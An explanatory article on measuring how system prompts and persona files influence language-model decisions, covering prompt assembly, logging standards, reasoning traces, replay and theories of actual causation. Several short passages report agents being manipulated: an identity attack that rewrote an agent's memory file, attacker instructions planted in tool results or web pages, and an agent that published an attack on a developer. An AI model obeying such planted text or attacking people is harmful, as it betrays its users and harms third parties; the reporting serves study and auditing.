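# How system prompts and personas influence individual language model decisions, and what recorded reasoning can show

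## How instructions reach a model, and what counts as influence

A system prompt is text that a developer or operator places before a conversation to instruct a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Users of these products rarely see it. It often includes a persona, which consists of a name, some traits and a manner of speaking. When the model refuses a request, approves a refund or deletes a file, people may want to know whether a particular line in the system prompt was responsible. This is hard to establish because training can push a model toward the same decision as the prompt does, and because the reasoning a model writes out is also output and may not record what happened inside it.

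### From instruction to token

A language model takes in one sequence of tokens (whole-number codes for short pieces of text) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Software around the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. A reply is this loop repeated until a stop token comes up. If x is the input and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the output tokens, the probability of a whole reply is the product

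P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Training aside, anything the developer wants from the model has to get into x. There is no separate slot for rules.

OpenAI's guide to harmony, the message format of its open-weight gpt-oss models, includes an example of how messages are joined into one string. Every message has a role (system, developer, user, assistant or tool), and special tokens mark its start (200006) and end (200007). The example starts with a system message that gives the model's identity, its knowledge cutoff, the date and how much reasoning to do. A developer message follows, with the instruction "Use a friendly tone." and definitions of three functions for looking up locations and weather. The user's question about the weather in San Francisco comes next, followed by an empty assistant message for the model to continue. The model generates a line of reasoning,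 a function call with the city as argument, and a token that halts generation. The application runs the function, appends the result (sunny, 20 degrees) as a tool message, and sends everything back as one longer string for a second call. The assembled prompt is the complete text the model receives for one call, after all joining and any cutting to length.

Conversation history reaches the model the same way, because the application sends the earlier turns again each time. OpenAI advises developers to delete the reasoning from earlier turns once the model has given its final answer, and to keep it only around tool calls. So by the second turn of an ordinary chat, the input usually contains the model's first answer but not the reasoning that preceded it.

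The terms are easy to confuse because, in the harmony format, the text that most people call the system prompt sits in the developer message, while the "system" message holds settings. OpenAI (2024) had already renamed the role from "system" to "developer" in the first version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. In ordinary use, "system prompt" covers both messages.

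Roles are also ranked. When instructions conflict, a gpt-oss model is supposed to put system above developer, developer above user, and tool results last. The model learns this ranking in training, and the format does not enforce it. An instruction in a prompt can affect the output only by shifting the probabilities of tokens. OpenClaw is an open-source framework for running agents (models that act through tools over many steps). Its documentation page *System prompt* describes the safety rules in OpenClaw's own prompt as "advisory" and refers operators to tool restrictions and sandboxing for enforcement.

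### Persona specifications

The persona specification is the part of the input that sets out the name, traits, values and manner the model should adopt. It can be part of a longer prompt. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reproduces a long assistant prompt in which the line "Claude uses a warm tone" sits among product facts, rules on refusing and advice to avoid the word "genuinely". ChatGPT has selectable personalities, which included Nerdy until OpenAI retired it in March 2026. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) quotes Nerdy's system prompt, which began "You are an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human". Agents may keep the persona in a file. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* includes the lines "Have opinions." and "Not a corporate drone. Not a sycophant."

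The same template also forbids leaking private things into shared spaces. This is more a rule than a trait, and it could determine whether an agent sends a document. There is no sharp line between persona text and ordinary instructions.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which twenty researchers spent two weeks probing OpenClaw agents that had email accounts and shell access. The paper describes how OpenClaw inserts the persona file, SOUL.md, into the model's context on every turn, along with files for operating instructions, tool notes, the agent's name and the user's profile. The persona text can change between turns because the agent can rewrite the file, and it may be incomplete because OpenClaw cuts long files short. Of these files, sub-agents, which an agent starts for side jobs, get only the operating instructions and tool notes by default,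 so they make their decisions without SOUL.md in their input.

Outsiders have trouble finding out what text a commercial chatbot received. Anthropic publishes only one version of its core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, other chats use unpublished versions. The company may also append reminders to the user's message, so the user's turn can contain text the user did not write. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, describes asking Fable 5.1 about a conversation-ending tool that the published prompt no longer mentions. The model gave detailed rules for the tool and attributed them to unpublished blocks that follow the core prompt. A model's account of its own input is weak evidence taken alone, but this one is consistent with what Anthropic acknowledges about unpublished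 versions.

### The character that training supplies

A language model has a character even without a persona prompt. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, much of it by or about people. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that it thereby learns to simulate many characters. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, as developers reinforce some replies and discourage others. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists the usual methods: fine-tuning on curated conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training against a written specification of the model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and in particular whether anything besides the Assistant character drives behaviour, but that uncertainty doesn't affect the weaker claim that a persona prompt always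 acts on a model that training has already shaped.

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained 11 personas into three small open models. For each persona, they wrote roughly ten first-person statements. A teacher model with these statements in its system prompt answered a set of requests in character, while the small model answered the same requests without them. Training pushed the small model towards the teacher's answers and away from its own, and a second round trained it on its self-descriptions and on conversations with itself. The persona was then in the model's weights, and nothing in the input revealed it. The trained personas also withstood adversarial prompting better than personas set by a system prompt.

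Shapira and colleagues divide the sources of an agent's behaviour between the provider, who shapes it through training and system-level constraints, and the owner, who shapes it through instruction files, permissions and settings. The same output can come from either source. OpenAI's models, for example, mentioned goblins more and more from GPT-5.1 onwards because a training reward meant to encourage ChatGPT's Nerdy style had favoured creature words. Responses given under the Nerdy prompt made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in other chats. The habit also spread to chats without the prompt, which accounted for a third of the mentions. When OpenAI tracked the habit through training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with the prompt and without it. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though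 it never launched with Nerdy.

The factor of 78 does not isolate the prompt's effect either, because people who choose a nerdy chatbot may well ask it different questions. A fair comparison keeps the question fixed and removes only the persona or instruction. The model's behavior without that persona or instruction is the model default.

### Reasoning traces

Many current models write out their reasoning about a request before they answer it, and this text is called the reasoning trace. In OpenAI's harmony format, the trace goes into a channel named "analysis" and the reply into one named "final", but these channels are only labels that the model also generates. In OpenAI's example, a model asked for 2 + 2 first writes that this is simple arithmetic and then writes the answer. The model generates both the trace and the answer in the same loop, one token at a time.

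The prompt can therefore shape a trace like any other output, and the trace is not a direct record of the computation. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, for example, Anthropic instructs the model that when it declines a request on child-safety grounds, it should state the principle but not the cues that revealed the problem, in both its reasoning and its reply. This is reasonable, because a precise account of the boundary teaches people how to get around it. But someone who searches such a trace for the deciding cue may not find it, because the model was instructed to leave it out.

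The trace can still change the answer, because each of its tokens becomes input for the next. Whether it also accurately describes what changed the answer is a separate question, called faithfulness. Users don't always see the trace. OpenAI tells developers who use gpt-oss not to show users the raw trace, because it did not train that text to the safety standards of the final answer. Some providers instead show a shortened rewrite, called a reasoning summary.

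### Decisions, influence and compliance

A decision is an output that someone can sort into a small set of alternatives, such as approve or refuse, or one tool call over another. Style can vary without changing the decision. OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT's personalities shows answers to "Do ants farm fungi?" in seven styles. All seven answers are yes, though the one in the Cynical style adds a remark about people who can't keep a houseplant alive.

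The influence of an instruction on a decision is the change in that decision's probability when someone removes the instruction and holds all else fixed:

influence = P(decision | full prompt) − P(decision | prompt without the instruction)

Suppose an AI shop assistant has the line "Refuse refunds without a receipt" in its system prompt, and a customer has lost the receipt. If the model refuses in 95 runs out of 100 with the line and in 15 without it, the line's influence is 0.80, the difference between the two refusal rates. If the model would refuse in 90 runs even without the line, because training made it cautious with money or because another line requires proof of purchase, the influence is only 0.05. The customer could read the same refusal, word for word, in both cases. Influence is negative when an instruction makes a decision less likely.

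Both terms are probabilities, so one output from each side isn't enough to estimate them. Another question on OpenAI's help page is whether one could teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket. The Default style answers "Technically… maybe" and Candid answers "not really". The personality may have changed the verdict, or a second sample in either style might have reached the opposite one.

Compliance is a much weaker notion. An output complies with an instruction if it does what the instruction asks, which anyone can check by comparing the two. In an example from Maiya and colleagues, the standard version of Llama 3.1 8B, asked where to buy steroids, replies "I can't help with that." If its system prompt included a rule against helping people find drugs, the model would presumably comply every time, with the rule contributing almost nothing. When either of two instructions would have been enough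 to produce an output (overdetermination), removing just one changes nothing, but it would be odd to conclude that neither mattered.

Occasionally the wording of a reply is enough to show that the prompt influenced it. The Fable 5.1 prompt contains a sample exchange in which a parent wants a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and the sample reply declines to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison sent the model the same request and got nearly the same sentences back, including the axolotl. No rerun is needed to conclude that the prompt produced the axolotl, because the chance of the model offering a comet-tailed skateboarding axolotl without it is tiny, which puts the second term of the formula close to zero. It is less clear that the prompt caused the refusal to draw Sonic, since the model might have declined anyway.

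An instruction's influence on one decision also differs from its average influence over many inputs. Suppose the receipt rule adds 0.80 to the chance of refusal for the one customer in twenty who has no receipt, and nothing for the others. Its average influence is 0.04, so a test on a random sample of customers would make the rule look weak despite its large effect on customers without receipts. Opposite effects can also cancel in an average, for example if a persona makes a model stricter with some requests and more lenient with others. Even a large average influence doesn't prove that the instruction influenced a given decision, which may be an exception.

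### Three questions to ask of any case

Asking whether an instruction produced a decision means asking three things, and they call for different evidence.

1. Was the instruction in the model's input? A log of the assembled prompt can answer this. A published prompt or a persona file on disk is only a guide to what the model received.
2. Would the decision have differed without it? This takes a comparison, normally reruns with the line edited out or with the persona removed or changed. Measurements inside the model can support the comparison, and causal theory has to bridge the gap between a shift in probability and a claim about one refusal that actually happened.
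3. Does the record show this? Here the material is the reasoning trace, any reasoning summary, and self-attribution, meaning the model's own statement of which parts of its input its answer depended on. To grade any of it, one first needs to know from reruns what made the difference.

Answering yes to one question does not settle the next. *Understanding What Shapes an AI Model's Responses*, a study of leaked system prompts from the telecoms company Orange, acknowledges that knowing what a prompt contains is not enough to measure its influence. A trace might cite the receipt rule when the model would have refused anyway, or omit the rule when it caused the refusal. Unless the match is as unlikely as the axolotl, an incident report that supplies only a prompt and a matching output leaves the second question open.

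## What a log can record, and what can be read from it

It is easy to check whether an instruction was in the model's input if someone saved the input, but often nobody did. Logging tools leave prompts out unless a developer turns that option on, and an agent's persona file may have changed since the decision. Even a perfect log doesn't show which part of the input influenced the decision, although some recent tools try to infer this from the log.

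### The fields of a decision record

A record of one decision should start with the complete assembled prompt. The system prompt alone is not enough, because an earlier message or a tool result may contain a line that contradicts it. The prompt is best captured just before it enters the model, since assembly can add or cut text until then.

The record also needs a hash of each persona file that went into the prompt. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and changing a single character produces a different one. The assembled prompt already contains the persona text, but the hash ties it to one version of the file, which helps in finding out who wrote a line and when. Hashes also save space, because the log can refer to a version by its hash and store the text only once. Agents of Chaos' *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), a dashboard on the website of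 the study by Shapira and colleagues, counts 4,838 turns by one agent, Ash, on 1 February 2026. If the log had stored 60,000 characters of workspace files for every turn, a default maximum in OpenClaw's documentation, it would contain about 290 million characters of mostly identical text for that day.

A log can also record the exact model version, which matters because developers often request a model by a general name and the provider decides which version to run. The sampling settings matter too. Temperature controls how strongly the random draw favours likely tokens. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, and higher values give other tokens more of a chance. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator.

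Tool definitions belong in the record because they are also prompt text. If a refund tool's description reads "use only after a manager approves", the model may refuse a refund for a reason that doesn't appear in the system prompt. Tool results can have the same effect, for instance when a web page contains hidden instructions.

The record should include both the model's raw output and the version that software has parsed into a reply and tool calls. A parser can drop text or repair a malformed call, so the logged action can differ from what the model generated. The record should also include the reasoning as the provider returned it, with a note on whether it is the trace itself, a summary or an encrypted block.

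Finally, the record should include any edits made to the reply before the user reads it, or to the conversation history before the next call to the model. Software may shorten old turns to save space, and a bug in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code once dropped earlier reasoning from the history.

Here is such a record, with invented values, for the shop assistant that refuses a refund:

| Field | Value |
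|---|---|
| Assembled prompt | 6,212 tokens, in full, including "You are Pip, the cheerful assistant of a shoe shop", "Refuse refunds without a receipt" and the customer's "I lost the receipt, can I still return these?" |
| Persona file | SOUL.md, SHA-256 hash 9f2c…41ab; 14,310 characters on disk, of which the first 12,000 went into the prompt |
| Model | requested: shop-chat; answered: shop-chat-2026-11-03 |
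| Sampling | temperature 0.7, seed 4417 |
| Tool definitions | look_up_order and issue_refund, with their full descriptions |
| Tool results | look_up_order returned "1 pair of boots, €62, paid in cash" |
| Raw output | the provider's response as it arrived, before the shop's software parsed it |
| Decision | refuse; no call to issue_refund |
| Reasoning | a 41-word summary; the provider counted 380 reasoning tokens |
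| Later edits | the shop's software added a link to the returns policy |

Suppose the last 2,310 characters of SOUL.md contain the line "Regular customers can always return shoes, receipt or not." The record shows that the model never received this exception, but someone who read only the file might conclude that the model had broken its own rules.

The record also shows that the receipt rule was in the prompt, but not whether the refusal depended on it.

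### What current logging standards cover

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common names and formats for the data software reports about its own operation. Its conventions for generative AI cover many of the fields above, but they are unfinished. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them in June 2026 to a separate repository, which had no official release by 21 August.

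The basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation such as a call to a model. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, every such span must name the operation and the provider. It should include the requested model when that is available, and the seed if the request has one. The temperature, the token counts and the model that answered are recommended. The system instructions, chat history, model output, tool definitions, and the arguments and results of tool calls are all opt-in.

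Under the conventions, logging software should not capture this content by default, because it is large and often sensitive. With the default settings, Pip's record would contain only the model names, the sampling settings, some token counts and the reason the model stopped generating. Without the prompt, nobody could check whether it included the receipt rule.

Popular coding tools follow the same default. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes how VS Code Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code export telemetry. Copilot exports system prompts, tool arguments and tool results only if developers turn on a separate setting.

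Opting in doesn't guarantee an exact copy either. Logging software may filter or truncate the messages. Developers can also attach a hook, which is their own code that runs before storage and may change the text, for example to keep card numbers out of the logs. OpenTelemetry's conventions specify that the software should record the changed version. An investigator then needs to know what the hook removed, because a line missing from the log may still have been in the prompt. For production systems, the conventions recommend storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference to it on the span.

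According to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), version 1.37 of the conventions replaced the separate event for each message with three combined fields, for system instructions, input messages and output messages. An instruction can be in either of the first two. In one of the samples in OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples*, the line "You are a helpful bot" is in the input messages, under the role "system", so a search of only the system-instructions field would miss it.

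OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* list of fields includes a prompt name, an agent version and a count of reasoning tokens, but no hash of a prompt or persona file. A version label such as "1.0.0" is a poor substitute for a hash because someone has to remember to change it.

### Why the file on disk is not the prompt

OpenClaw publishes its assembly rules, so it is a good example of how much a persona file can differ from what appears in the prompt. The simplest cause is truncation. The February 2026 version that Shapira and colleagues describe cut each file at 20,000 characters by default. By May the default was 12,000, and by July it was 20,000 again. With default settings, a SOUL.md of 15,000 characters would therefore have been included in full in February, lost a fifth of its text in May and been included in full again in July, even if nobody had edited it. OpenClaw also caps the combined length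 of all the files at 60,000 characters.

Shapira and colleagues explain that OpenClaw inserts MEMORY.md, the agent's long-term notes, into the prompt only in private sessions. An agent may therefore act on a remembered preference when its owner writes to it directly but ignore that preference in a group chat. Operators can also install a hook that replaces SOUL.md with another persona during prompt assembly, without changing the file on disk.

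It is also uncertain when OpenClaw inserts the files. According to the pages cited so far, it does so on every turn, but another page of its documentation mentions only the first turn of a new session. If the file changes during a conversation, the model receives the new text with the next message if OpenClaw inserts the files every turn, but otherwise may not receive it until the next session.

The framework itself may not have the final text of the prompt. When OpenClaw runs on top of Codex, it passes SOUL.md as developer instructions and usually adds a note on how to search MEMORY.md instead of pasting in the file. Codex can then add more material. OpenClaw's developers keep snapshots of these prompts for testing, but warn that they are "not a byte-for-byte raw OpenAI request capture". Anyone who uses a hosted model has the same problem. They can log the request they sent, but the provider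 may add text after that, as Anthropic acknowledges doing in its own chat product.

Agents also rewrite their files. Agents of Chaos counts 707 edits to markdown files (the plain-text format OpenClaw uses) by three agents over 22 days and 335 sessions. Many of these files were essays, task lists and daily logs that OpenClaw does not automatically insert into the prompt, so the total is a poor measure of how often a persona changed. The 71 writes to MEMORY.md are more relevant because OpenClaw does insert that file in private sessions.

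In one incident in the study, on 11 February, the agent Ash rewrote its entire MEMORY.md twice within ten minutes during an attack on its identity. The second version still called it "Amber", and the attacker still controlled the contents. Ash took back its old name in a separate session, for which the dashboard shows no full rewrite of the file. A day later, nobody could work out from the file alone what Ash's prompt had contained at a given moment of the attack. A similar difficulty affects the case of MJ Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent that published an attack on a software developer and whose persona file became known only afterwards.

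OpenClaw's "/context list" command shows how long each file is on disk and how much of it went into the prompt. For skills, which are instruction files that the model opens when it needs them, OpenClaw already puts a hash of the contents in the prompt as a signal to reread any skill that has changed. An operator who logged the same kind of hash for SOUL.md on every call, and kept the old versions of the file, could reconstruct most of what this section has described as lost.

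### What providers return of the reasoning

Operators have the least control over the reasoning field. According to their developer documentation, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restricted it for their 2025 models. OpenAI withheld the raw trace of its hosted reasoning models. Developers could request a summary, as well as an encrypted block that they could send back with the next call but could not read. Anthropic returned the full trace for Claude Sonnet 3.7 but switched to summaries with Claude 4, and attached a signature that contained the full reasoning in encrypted form. Google offered "thought summaries" for Gemini on request, along with encrypted "thought signatures" that kept the reasoning available to the model across turns. These rules change from one model to the next, so a record should note which form of the reasoning it holds.

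Searching a summary is an unreliable way to find out what the full reasoning trace contains. Pip's 380 reasoning tokens might come to almost 300 words, and the summary has 41. If the summary doesn't mention the receipt rule, the trace may still contain a long discussion of it. The token count gives a rough idea of how much text the summary leaves out. The encrypted block is also worth storing, even though the operator can't read it, because the provider may be able to decrypt it in an investigation.

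Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can keep the complete reasoning trace along with the exact prompt. A company that hosts an open-weight model can still hide the trace from its customers. Even a complete trace may not faithfully reflect how the model reached its decision.

### Replaying a logged call

A complete record makes it possible to check a decision by sending the same input again, but the answer may well differ. At any temperature above zero, random sampling alone can change the decision. A seed should make the sampling repeatable, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely to return same result".

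Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draws but not all of the variation. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic,

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

because 0.1 is too small to register next to 10²⁰. A language model adds up huge quantities of numbers for every token. Servers process requests from many customers together in batches, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the additions. The same prompt may therefore get slightly different token scores on a busy server than on a quiet one. Usually this makes no difference. But when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny shift can change which one comes first, and from then on the model continues from a different text.

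Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to talk about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After they rewrote the arithmetic so that its order no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 responses were identical.

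This kind of noise usually won't change a decision with a wide margin if the model answers immediately. It is more likely to affect models that reason first, because hundreds of tokens come before the decision, and a near-tie at any of them can change the reasoning that follows.

Deterministic inference, as this fix is called, solves only the arithmetic problem. It doesn't help if the provider has put a newer model behind the same name, changed the hidden instructions or retired the model. Logging the version that answered will reveal a newer model if the provider gives each version its own name, but it won't reveal a change to the hidden instructions. Only someone who holds the weights and controls the serving software can rule out all three changes, which is another advantage of open models.

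Exact replay, where possible, is mainly useful for testing the record. If the replayed output matches a long logged output token for token, the record almost certainly contains everything that mattered. If it doesn't match, something is missing or altered. But an exact match doesn't show whether the receipt rule influenced the output, because the rule was present in both runs.

### Inferring the basis of an action from its history

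Rerunning an agent is expensive and sometimes impossible, so some researchers try to work out from the log alone what an action was based on. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, September 2026) introduces a benchmark for this called A3Bench. Each item contains an agent's history, one action it took, and a question about that action. The task is to find the step in the history where the answer first appears, called the source, and the later steps that carried it to the action.

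One action can depend on several things. When an airline's agent cancels a reservation, the decision may be based on a rule in its policy, while the reservation number comes from the customer's message. A3Bench has 1,396 questions of four types. Policy-basis questions concern the rule that governed an action, and parameter-provenance questions concern the source of a value such as the reservation number. Failure-propagation questions are about how an earlier error affected a later action, and unsafe-behaviour questions are about what led to a harmful action, such as instructions that an attacker planted in a tool result. The histories come from two existing sets of simulated tasks, with agents that ran on GPT-4.1 or Qwen3.5-9B.

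Liu and colleagues' own method doesn't use the agent's model at all. Instead it gives the history to small open models with two or three billion parameters. It works as follows:

1. A template turns the action into an alternative that lacks the part in question. For a question about the reservation number, the alternative would be to proceed without committing to that number.
2. The small model reads the history and then chooses between the real action and the alternative. The method measures the margin by which it prefers the real action, once with the options in each order, and takes the average, J.
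3. The method computes how strongly J reacts to a small change in each token of the history. This is the size of the gradient of J with respect to the token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model).
4. It then gives extra weight to tokens that resemble the question. The score of token i is

   wᵢ = ‖∇ᵢJ‖₁ × exp(Rᵢ / τ)

   where Rᵢ is the similarity between the token and the question, and τ sets how much this similarity counts.
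5. It adds up the scores within each step, divides by the square root of the number of tokens so that long steps don't win automatically, and ranks the steps.

Three small models do this separately. If they agree on the top step, that step is the answer. Otherwise, a fourth model chooses among their leading candidates.

The main test used 1,041 questions about GPT-4.1 agents. The strongest competitor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which simply read the history and the question. The percentages show how often each found the labelled source:

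| Question type | Liu and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy basis | 85.9 | 54.3 |
| Parameter provenance | 36.5 | 67.7 |
| Failure propagation | 41.6 | 22.2 |
| Unsafe behaviour | 94.8 | 98.8 |
| All | 64.5 | 60.4 |

The overall lead is small, but it combines large differences in both directions. On policy questions, Sonnet often picked a general statement about what the agent could do. In one example, a shop's agent asked a customer to confirm a new address before changing it. Liu and colleagues' method found the clause that requires confirmation before any change to the database, while Sonnet chose a generic description of the agent's abilities. On parameter questions, the small models tended to pick a later mention of a value rather than the step that introduced it.

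These scores measure agreement with labels, so they depend on how the labels were made. GPT-5.6 drafted them, and people with experience of agent systems reviewed them. Two reviewers then audited the sources and agreed on 97.2% of the 109 items they both checked. At least one reviewer flagged 246 items, 17.6% of the benchmark. Liu and colleagues report that in all of these another step was also a plausible source, and that the reviewers settled on one by discussion. The same method came first overall when the flagged items were left out.

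None of these checks involved rerunning the agent. Testing a policy-basis label that way would mean deleting the labelled clause and seeing whether the agent still took the action. Liu and colleagues included a method that removes one step at a time and measures how much less likely the action becomes. But they treated it as a competing method and scored it against the labels, using small models that had not taken the actions. The step it ranked highest matched the label in only 32% to 45% of cases. This could mean the method is weak, or that the labelled step is often not the one that matters most to the model's choice.

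The results for agents that ran on Qwen3.5-9B also suggest that the labels may not record what influenced the acting model. The researchers could apply their method to that same model, but the method was better at finding the labelled sources with some other models, including one with only two billion parameters. If the labels recorded what had influenced Qwen3.5-9B, one would expect its own gradients to have an advantage. This isn't conclusive, because gradients are a crude measure of influence, but it fits the researchers' description of their task, which they distinguish from finding causes inside the acting model.

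A policy-basis answer therefore identifies the rule that applies to an action. For Pip's refusal, the right answer would be "Refuse refunds without a receipt", even if the model would usually have refused without that line. The method is still useful when a long system prompt contains perhaps a hundred rules. If it usually ranks the relevant rule near the top, an investigator can test the prompt by removing the highest-ranked lines first.

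### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on logs and explanations that apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. It doesn't list prompts, persona files or reasoning among the things to record. Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 doesn't explicitly require it to say whether a particular instruction changed the outcome, so an explanation that correctly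 cited the receipt rule might be enough even if the rule had almost no influence on the decision. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 relies on the same list of uses, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

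## What it means to say that an instruction caused one decision

A complete log shows what the model received, and reruns show how often it makes a decision with and without a given line. Whether the line caused one particular decision also depends on what "caused" means. Philosophers call causation in a particular case "actual causation", to distinguish it from general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer". The most common definition of actual causation works badly for prompts that make the same point twice, and the proposed fixes sometimes lead to different conclusions.

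### The but-for test

Under the but-for test, which courts also use, an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Take an invented agent that handles refunds for a shop. Its system prompt contains line A, "be generous to loyal customers", and line B, "never lose a customer over a small sum". A loyal customer asks for a small refund that the shop's policy doesn't strictly allow, and the agent approves it. Reruns of the same request with four versions of the prompt give these rates:

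| Lines in the prompt | Runs that end in approval |
|---|---|
| A and B | 90% |
| B only | 88% |
| A only | 87% |
| Neither | 20% |

Removing line A lowers the approval rate by 2 points, and removing line B lowers it by 3. Removing both lowers it by 70, and the model then refuses four times out of five. Someone who tested the lines only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters much and that the model tends to approve by default.

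This is overdetermination, since either line is usually enough on its own and removing just one usually doesn't change the decision. Courts have run into the same problem, and Australia's High Court held in 1991 that the but-for test is useful but can't be the only test of causation. Overdetermination is probably common in system prompts because developers tend to repeat the instructions they care about. A persona or the model's training may also push the model toward the same decision as the rules.

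### Repairs from theories of actual causation

The repairs are easier to understand if we ignore randomness at first. Suppose that, in one run, either line alone would have been enough for the agent to approve, and that it would have refused with neither.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, compares three versions of a definition that he and Judea Pearl first proposed in 2001. All three describe a situation with variables and equations. Here the equation is

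approval = A or B

where A and B stand for the presence of each line. The 2001 version and its 2005 update let one change other parts of the situation before applying the but-for test. If one deletes line B, the approval depends on line A, so line A is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is line B. Further conditions limit which changes are allowed, since otherwise almost anything could count as a cause.

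Halpern's modified version is stricter. It lets us hold other variables at their actual values, but not change them. Line B was in the prompt, so it has to stay there while we test line A, and deleting line A then makes no difference. The decision changes only if both lines are deleted, so the pair is the cause and each line is only part of it. Halpern's example is a forest fire that follows both a lightning strike and an arsonist's match, when either alone would have burned the forest down. If the fire had needed both, each would be a cause under all three versions. Halpern considers it an advantage of the modified version that it distinguishes these two situations.

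Another test, developed by the legal scholar Richard Wright in the 1980s, is NESS, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough for the outcome, and the set would not have been enough without it. Line A and the customer's loyalty form such a set, because together they are enough for approval and loyalty alone is not. Line A is therefore a cause, even though line B was also in the prompt. Line B and the small sum form another such set. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, translates the test into the same kind of equations that Halpern uses and adds the condition that, roughly, the absence of the cause must not itself have been enough for the outcome. Line A meets this condition too, because leaving it out gives the agent no reason to approve.

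*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) objects that Wright's test doesn't define "sufficient". This is a serious gap for language models. With line A alone, the agent approves in 87% of runs, so the line isn't strictly sufficient. The test makes sense only for a single run, with its random draws taken as given.

These theories disagree less than they seem to. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which a version of the NESS test agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition, and in his later paper Halpern admits that he knows no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one. Whether line A is a cause or part of one matters little to someone investigating the refund, because both lines contributed on any of these accounts. The investigator can find this out by removing them together.

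Preemption is a harder case. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), which still uses Halpern's modified definition, distinguishes it from overdetermination. In preemption, two routes could each have produced the outcome, but only one operated. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later, so her throw fails the but-for test. Halpern handles this by adding variables for whose rock hit. If one holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was the cause.

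Suppose the refund agent's reasoning trace mentions the customer's loyalty but not the small sum. If the trace is faithful, line A took effect first, as Suzy's rock did. We can then add a variable for each reason, hold fixed that the small sum played no part, and find that line A was the cause and line B was not. But if the small sum affected the decision and the trace omitted it, the value we held fixed is wrong, and so is the conclusion.

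### The probability of necessity

To apply the theories so far, we need to know what this run would have done with a different prompt. The log can't show that, because it records only the approval that happened. The agent approves in 90% of runs with the two lines and in 20% without them, so this approval may be one that would have happened anyway.

One can ask for the probability that an instruction caused a decision. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity, or PN, as the probability that the outcome would not have happened without the cause, given that both happened. PN concerns only the runs that ended in approval, unlike influence, which compares all runs.

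Rerun rates limit PN but don't determine it. Suppose there are 100 sets of random draws, each of which leads to a definite decision under each prompt. With both lines in the prompt, 90 sets lead to approval and 10 to refusal. Without the lines, 20 lead to approval. How many of the 90 approvals depended on the lines?

- At most 20 of the 90 would have been approvals anyway, so at least 70 depended on the lines.
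- The 20 approvals without the lines might include all 10 cases that end in refusal with them. Then only 10 of the 90 would have been approvals anyway, and 80 depended on the lines.

PN for the pair is therefore between 70/90 and 80/90, or 0.78 and 0.89. If p is the approval rate with the lines and q the rate without them, the general formula is

max(0, p − q) / p ≤ PN ≤ min(p, 1 − q) / p

For line A, with line B kept in the prompt, p is 0.90 and q is 0.88. The bounds are therefore 0.02/0.90, or about 0.02, and 0.12/0.90, or about 0.13. This approval likely depended on the pair of lines, but it is unlikely to have depended on line A.

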